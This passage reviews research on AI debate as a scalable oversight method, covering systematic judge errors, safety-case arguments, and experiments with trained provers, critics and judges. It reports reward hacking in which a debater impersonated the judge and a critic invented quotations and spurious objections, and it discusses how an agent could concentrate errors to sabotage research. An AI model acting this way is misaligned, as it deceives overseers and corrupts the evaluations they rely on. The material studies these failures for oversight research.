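In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider what could go wrong if AI agents did most of the research on making AI safe. They argue that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's. They also warn that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

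AISI asks whether a debate could settle whether two pieces of evidence are independent, but the judge of that debate may share the misconception that makes them dependent.

### Assuming errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) replaces the assumption that errors are independent with a weaker one: the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, nobody knows which ones, and the errors may have any cause. The protocol should support an answer only if no such set of errors could overturn it, and should otherwise report uncertainty.

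Irving lets Bob overrule the judge. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as misjudged, and he may change the judge's answers to those questions as he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors within this limit.

A rule that covers every possible question is far too long to write down, so Irving represents it by a saved snapshot of Bob, called Cliff. The protocol can query Cliff on whether to overrule the judge on a question, and it rewinds him after each answer. Before the debate, it queries him on randomly drawn questions to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 3,000 questions, and no human has to answer them. But Cliff has to work out which questions will matter before the debate reaches them, which may be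 very hard. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

This rule makes it hard for an honest Alice to win. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob may overrule the judge on 1,000 of them. If 66 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, Bob can reverse the majority by changing 17 answers, and Alice loses. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Irving's post. The questions relevant to any one claim are usually a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob may be able to change the answers to all of them.

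The proposal still assumes that people's error rate is below a known limit, measured over a known range of questions. Wei Dai asked how anyone could check this when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested having larger or more expert teams spend more time on the same questions and comparing the results, which would find careless mistakes but not ones that the experts share. He also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops being useful for the task, then lowering it slightly, though he acknowledged that this sets ε by what keeps the protocol useful rather than by what is safe.

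### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

An accurate measurement of the judge's error rate can still be misleading. Suppose the judge gets 0.1% of ordinary questions wrong. A dishonest Alice can word and split her claim in many ways and predict how the judge will respond to each. If she considers 5,000 possible final questions, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being one that the judge gets wrong in her favour, she finds at least one 99.3% of the time, so the judge is almost always wrong when she chooses the question.

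Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters ask them. If a debate makes no question more than c times as likely as normal, the judge's error rate can grow by at most a factor of c. An error rate of 0.1% could therefore rise to 10% if c is 100, and to 100% if c is 1,000, which leaves no guarantee. Testers can instead collect the debaters' questions and measure the judge's error rate on those, provided they can find the right answers. But they would have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed the debaters' behaviour.

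Choosing subclaims at random doesn't solve the problem, because Alice writes the list Bob chooses from. The guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* holds for every individual claim, but it treats the judge's answers as the truth.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive. For example, suppose an agent makes 900 mistakes that reviewers catch 99% of the time and 100 that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers then catch about 90% of all the mistakes. If training removes exactly the ones they caught, 99 are left, and the same reviewers would catch only about 18% of those.

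A limit on the error rate for every question would prevent steering. Zhang and colleagues assume such a limit for each check a person makes. This assumption is much stronger than a low average error rate, because a judge with an average error rate of 1% may be wrong every time on one question in a hundred.

It may be difficult to make judges that reliable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. In two studies, people given extra help in judging a language model's answers did no better overall than people who simply discussed the questions with the model.

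### Deliberate mistakes, accidental mistakes and honesty

AISI expects deliberate mistakes to do more damage than accidental ones. Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on 1,000 answers, and the only single error that would overturn it is about which country's law applies. A careless debater who gets one answer wrong at random spoils the verdict in about one contract in 1,000, while a dishonest debater can spoil it every time by getting that question wrong on purpose. The sensitivity ρ is the same in both cases, because it is defined as if errors fall wherever they do the most damage.

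AISI therefore conjectures that a protocol could prevent deliberate mistakes under weaker stability requirements than it needs for accidental ones. Such a protocol might accept the contract argument, since the remaining errors would rarely affect the one answer that matters. AISI offers this as an intuition for researchers to formalise.

It also asks whether debate could guarantee honesty when it can't guarantee correctness. It tentatively defines Alice as honest if no small program that can consult her does much better than chance at spotting her mistakes. Suppose she gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a small program that questions her further flags 50 of the wrong answers but only nine of the 900 right ones. She fails the test, because she evidently has information about her mistakes that her answers don't reflect. If the program flags right and wrong answers at the same rate,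 it has found no sign of dishonesty.

This definition separates two cases that the existing theorems treat alike. If Alice claims that a large composite number is prime, she is being dishonest even if she can't find a factor, because she can run a primality test and learn that the claim is false. If she makes one undetectable slip in a long proof, she is honest but wrong. A guarantee of correctness has to cover both cases, but a guarantee of honesty only has to cover the first.

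*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published after AISI posed these questions, still requires stable arguments and aims for correctness. Its lower bound is on the number of questions a checker needs to decide whether a claim is true, so a protocol that tests only whether Alice is honest might need fewer. But honesty would not protect against a mistake that Alice and the judge share and neither can notice, because her answer would be honest and the judge would accept it.

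### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research in a sealed data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper, and then its operators reset the data centre. The sketch argues that debate training makes the agent answer correctly in all but a small fraction ε of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate that low, and that the agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

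The judge in this sketch is a model that simulates human judgment. The argument therefore needs one limit on people's systematic errors and another on how far the simulation departs from what people would say. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. This is plausible, because if the judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong at random, the correct answer still wins 90% of debates and training still favours it. But where the judge is systematically wrong, training rewards the wrong answer every time.

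UK AISI suggests gathering evidence about people's errors from trial debates and from comparisons with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify. It also doesn't know how low the systematic error rate has to be. It offers no evidence yet for the assumption that arguments are stable. It suggests that aiming only for honesty might remove the need for this assumption, but its sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers.

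UK AISI acknowledges that the argument is not very strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that safety cases of this kind are mostly attempts to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

UK AISI assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as a highly competent saboteur could do. Safety then depends on how many errors the agent makes in one run. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions per run, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and would need 30 bad actions to sabotage the research. It then averages ten errors per run. If the errors are independent, it reaches 30 about once in four million runs. If it can concentrate its errors in particular runs, it can reach 30 in a third of all runs at the same average error rate. The resets are meant to stop errors from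 adding up across runs, but UK AISI notes that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

The final check has a similar weakness. The developers use a paper only if the judge finds it true in every debate in a series. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of accepting a false paper in each of five debates, the paper passes all five about once in 100,000. But if a bias makes the judge accept it in all five debates 5% of the time, it passes at least once in 20.

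## Error rates of trained provers and debaters

The debate safety case assumes that training leaves an AI agent with few errors. Experiments have begun to measure how many errors trained provers and debaters make. But a trained model doesn't fit the classical definition of an honest prover, so researchers first had to change the definition.

### Provers that succeed on most inputs

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that the classical theory gives no guarantee for a prover that is almost honest. They keep the usual soundness requirement and use a fixed program as the verifier, but they require the model to do well only on average. A model is β-self-proving if, for an input drawn at random from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β.

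If the soundness error is s, such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. More usefully, a user can check the particular answer they received instead of relying on the model's average accuracy. But β applies only to the chosen distribution, so users with unusual inputs may get far fewer proofs.

Amit and colleagues trained a small, 6.3-million-parameter language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. A wrong answer has no valid proof, so the soundness error is zero. The verifier also rejects a correct answer if one coefficient is off by one.

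The table gives the results on 1,000 test pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After the simplest proof training, the model found the right answer but failed to prove it for 38.5% of the pairs. These failures are clear cases of honest error, because the claims were true and nothing in the training rewarded deception. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples cut this failure rate to 2.6%. The model also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the examples contained, so it did more than copy them. Training with rewards was slower, taking four million iterations compared with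 100,000 for the other methods.

With a soundness error of zero, a user whose proof fails can safely ask for another, but the test doesn't show whether the same pairs would fail again.

Training with rewards from a verifier has since become a standard method for large language models. However, the verifier may only compare the model's answer with a stored correct one. This can make the model more accurate without enabling it to prove to a user that its answer to a new question is correct.

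Amit and colleagues also define a version for approximate answers, such as an estimate of the number of primes below a given limit. The verifier must reject answers that are too far off, but it only has to accept exact ones (the acceptance threshold Δ0 is zero), so a prover that is always slightly wrong has no guarantee of being accepted.

A prover can give a wrong answer or fail to prove a right one, and training can treat these failures separately. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes answers from a fixed solver and trains a second model to write a checkable proof of each one, so the second model can't make the proof easier to write by changing the answer.

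### When the verifier is trained too

For most tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier by hand. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) instead train a neural network on labelled examples to question the prover and decide when to accept. They prove that a valid proof system corresponds to an approximate equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and each player's loss depends on the worst case over all inputs.

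Ordinary training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples, which can leave the worst case as bad as before. No one can derive a soundness proof from the network's weights, so researchers have to run provers against the trained verifier and count how often it accepts a false claim. The measured error rate is optimistic, because an untested prover might fool the verifier more often. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) aims for an intermediate guarantee, in which a learned verifier accepts no false reasoning on most problems from a distribution but rejects a small fraction η of correct reasoning.

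In Hammond and Adam-Day's first task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from their labels. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each and held out a fifth of the pairs for testing. The verifier's network was too shallow to solve the task alone, but with one prover to question, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Debate between two provers did not improve on this, probably because the task has a simple solution that suits a single prover, in which the verifier picks a point in one graph and asks for the matching point in the other.

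The second task was to check computer programs. It used 4,877 programming problems with two solutions each, one of which had a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, and both were fine-tuned on their successful runs for eight rounds. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 975 solutions. Training with one prover, or with two that couldn't communicate, raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone.

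To get closer to the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better than the verifier alone, and the one with two cooperating provers did best. But this measure detects only near-certain failures. A program on which a prover can fool the verifier half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being counted as a failure.

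In debate, the verifier rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the debater arguing for rejection has an easier job because it needs only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. Their training method made this worse by keeping only the runs in which the verifier was right. When they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some runs (80% at first, falling to none), worst-case performance improved in every protocol, especially debate. So a debater with a true claim can lose often without making a mistake, because of how the verifier learned.

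*Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a ready-made language model used as the verifier may reject good arguments and miss flaws in bad ones when the questions are near the limit of what it understands.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou repeated the test with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct. At the end, a stronger language model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the remaining subclaim several times, and the majority judgment was final.

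Bob's penalty for each subclaim was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is his probability and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If he gives a true subclaim 70%, the penalty is 0.09, and if he answers 50%, it is 0.25 whether or not the subclaim is true. Alice received rewards for picking subclaims on which Bob was badly wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct final answers. She also received a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training updated Bob after every iteration and Alice after every fifth.

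Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and his scores fluctuated without steadily improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob's probabilities were all near 50%, although he had access to the passage.

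The theorem assumes that Bob gives well-calibrated probabilities, that Alice's arguments are stable, and that the oracle at the end is reliable. Guan and Hou report that none of these assumptions held. Bob did not learn to give calibrated probabilities, Alice's arguments were not even coherent, and the oracle's verdicts on vague subclaims were noisy, so the rewards had little to do with correctness. Each failure made the others worse, because incoherent subclaims are hard to judge and neither player can learn from noisy verdicts. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives may be right in theory and still give gradient-based training no useful signal. They call the failure structural rather than a result of small models.

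The experiment doesn't really support that last point. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, so the smallest Alice received at most 20 updates. She had barely changed by then, so her play can't show where the incentives lead. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among their limitations, and the largest model took four days to train for 120 iterations. They also trained Bob directly on the oracle's labels rather than on the payoffs in the theorem. Their result is better evidence that models of this size can't yet play the game than that good players would be led astray. They also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol handles obfuscation.

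### Debate training with a weaker judge

A larger experiment found that training can work with a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. Neither the judge nor the training process has access to the correct answers.

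Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her rewards kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, so she was still wrong on about one problem in four. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

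In one variation, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, with occasional slips such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training she ignored the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. The rewards had removed her deliberate errors but not her honest ones. However, an instruction is easier to unlearn than a motive acquired in training, and Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test.

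Bob's errors were less like honest mistakes. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when Alice lost. By late in training he rarely conceded and instead quibbled over the wording of the problem. When the judge was weakened, he invented quotations. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

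They then rewarded Bob for the truth, using the correct answers. Bob quickly became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The theorems mostly assume this second skill, because their judge checks the last step without error.

### Critics that choose their own side

A critic that must always attack will attack correct answers, so its record doesn't show how often it is honestly mistaken. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic choose whether to disagree. One model proposes an answer, the critic agrees or disagrees with it, both argue their case, and a weaker model judges. The models had no special training for debate. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where automatic checks show whether an answer is correct.

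The table shows error rates calculated from their counts. "Right rejected" is the share of right answers that the critic or judge rejected, and "wrong accepted" is the share of wrong answers that it accepted.

| Debaters, judge | Debates | Critic: right rejected | Critic: wrong accepted | Judge: right rejected | Judge: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 120 | 1% | 22% | 0% | 22% |
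| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 119 | 3% | 51% | 1% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 982 | 4% | 53% | 5% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 976 | 5% | 27% | 5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 988 | 16% | 37% | 11% | 43% |

Proposers with right answers lost between 0% and 11% of the time. The 0% rate is based on only 75 right answers, so the true rate could be as high as 4%. Proposers with wrong answers won much more often than that, mainly because the critic also missed the mistake.

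In three of the five pairings, the judge was more accurate with debate than with the proposer alone. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Those judges also did less of their own checking when a critic took part. The share of the smaller gpt-oss model's correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 82% to 31%.

Some critics repeated their mistakes after the proposer replied. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the correct grid but objected to the proposer's identical grid because it misread a 6 as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the objection. On a programming problem, a Qwen critic skipped one update while tracing a correct program, and it presented the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Asking again did not remove these honest errors, which is a problem for protocols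 that rely on repetition.

Other experiments assign each debater an answer to defend. The judge's error rate is then the rate at which the debater with the true answer loses. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2 as judge was right 84.9% of the time before the debate and 90.4% after it, so the debater with the true answer lost 9.6% of debates. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, so that debater lost 21%. The percentages are consistent with samples of 198 and 95 questions, and the drop with Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

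These losses are hard to interpret as honest errors, because the "honest" debater may be arguing against its own judgment. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a model assigned the true answer doesn't necessarily believe it, and that its opponent may sincerely believe the false one.

### Measured rates beside the theorems' allowances

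The theorems limit how often a debater may answer a subclaim wrongly. The closest measured equivalent is how often critics in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The best of the five critics, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 11 of 120 cases, or 9.2%. The table compares this rate with the limits estimated earlier for ρ = 4 and independent mistakes. The last column gives the number of questions a debater would have to answer without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is within the limit.

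| Protocol | Allowed error rate per answer | Measured rate as a multiple of it | Answers needed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by weight, 1 level | 1 in 8 | 0.7 | 23 |
| Sampling by weight, 3 levels | 1 in 384 | 35 | 1,150 |
| Sampling by weight, 5 levels | 1 in 10,240 | 940 | 31,000 |
| Prover-estimator, 5 levels | 1 in 3.6 million | 330,000 | 11 million |

So the best critic is accurate enough for a one-level debate, but not nearly accurate enough for a deeper one. If mistakes are correlated, the first three limits are five times stricter, and the critic doesn't meet even the first.

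The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a subclaim such as "this paper supports the assumption" may be much easier to judge than a whole puzzle. The lowest error rate in these experiments is 0.2%, from the small model that only gave greatest common divisors, a task that Euclid's algorithm solves exactly. That rate is just low enough for three levels but about 20 times too high for five.

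The prover-estimator theorem allows Alice to lack a correct answer or a stable argument on only about 1 in 80,000 whole questions. Kenton and colleagues' debate-trained Alice was wrong on about a quarter of questions, which is about 20,000 times as often.

Spot-checking requires less accuracy. The counting rule tolerates an error rate of ε/4, so if a prover is wrong 9.2% of the time, the computation's output must stay the same even when 37% of the answers change. The digit vote in the MNIST experiment comes fairly close, tolerating changes to about 30% of the answers, but a contract in which every passage must be correct does not.

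Better models will narrow these gaps, but detecting the improvement will require larger tests. Elasky and colleagues ran fewer than 1,000 debates for each pairing, which is too few to show that a debater is accurate enough for three levels, even if it makes no mistakes.
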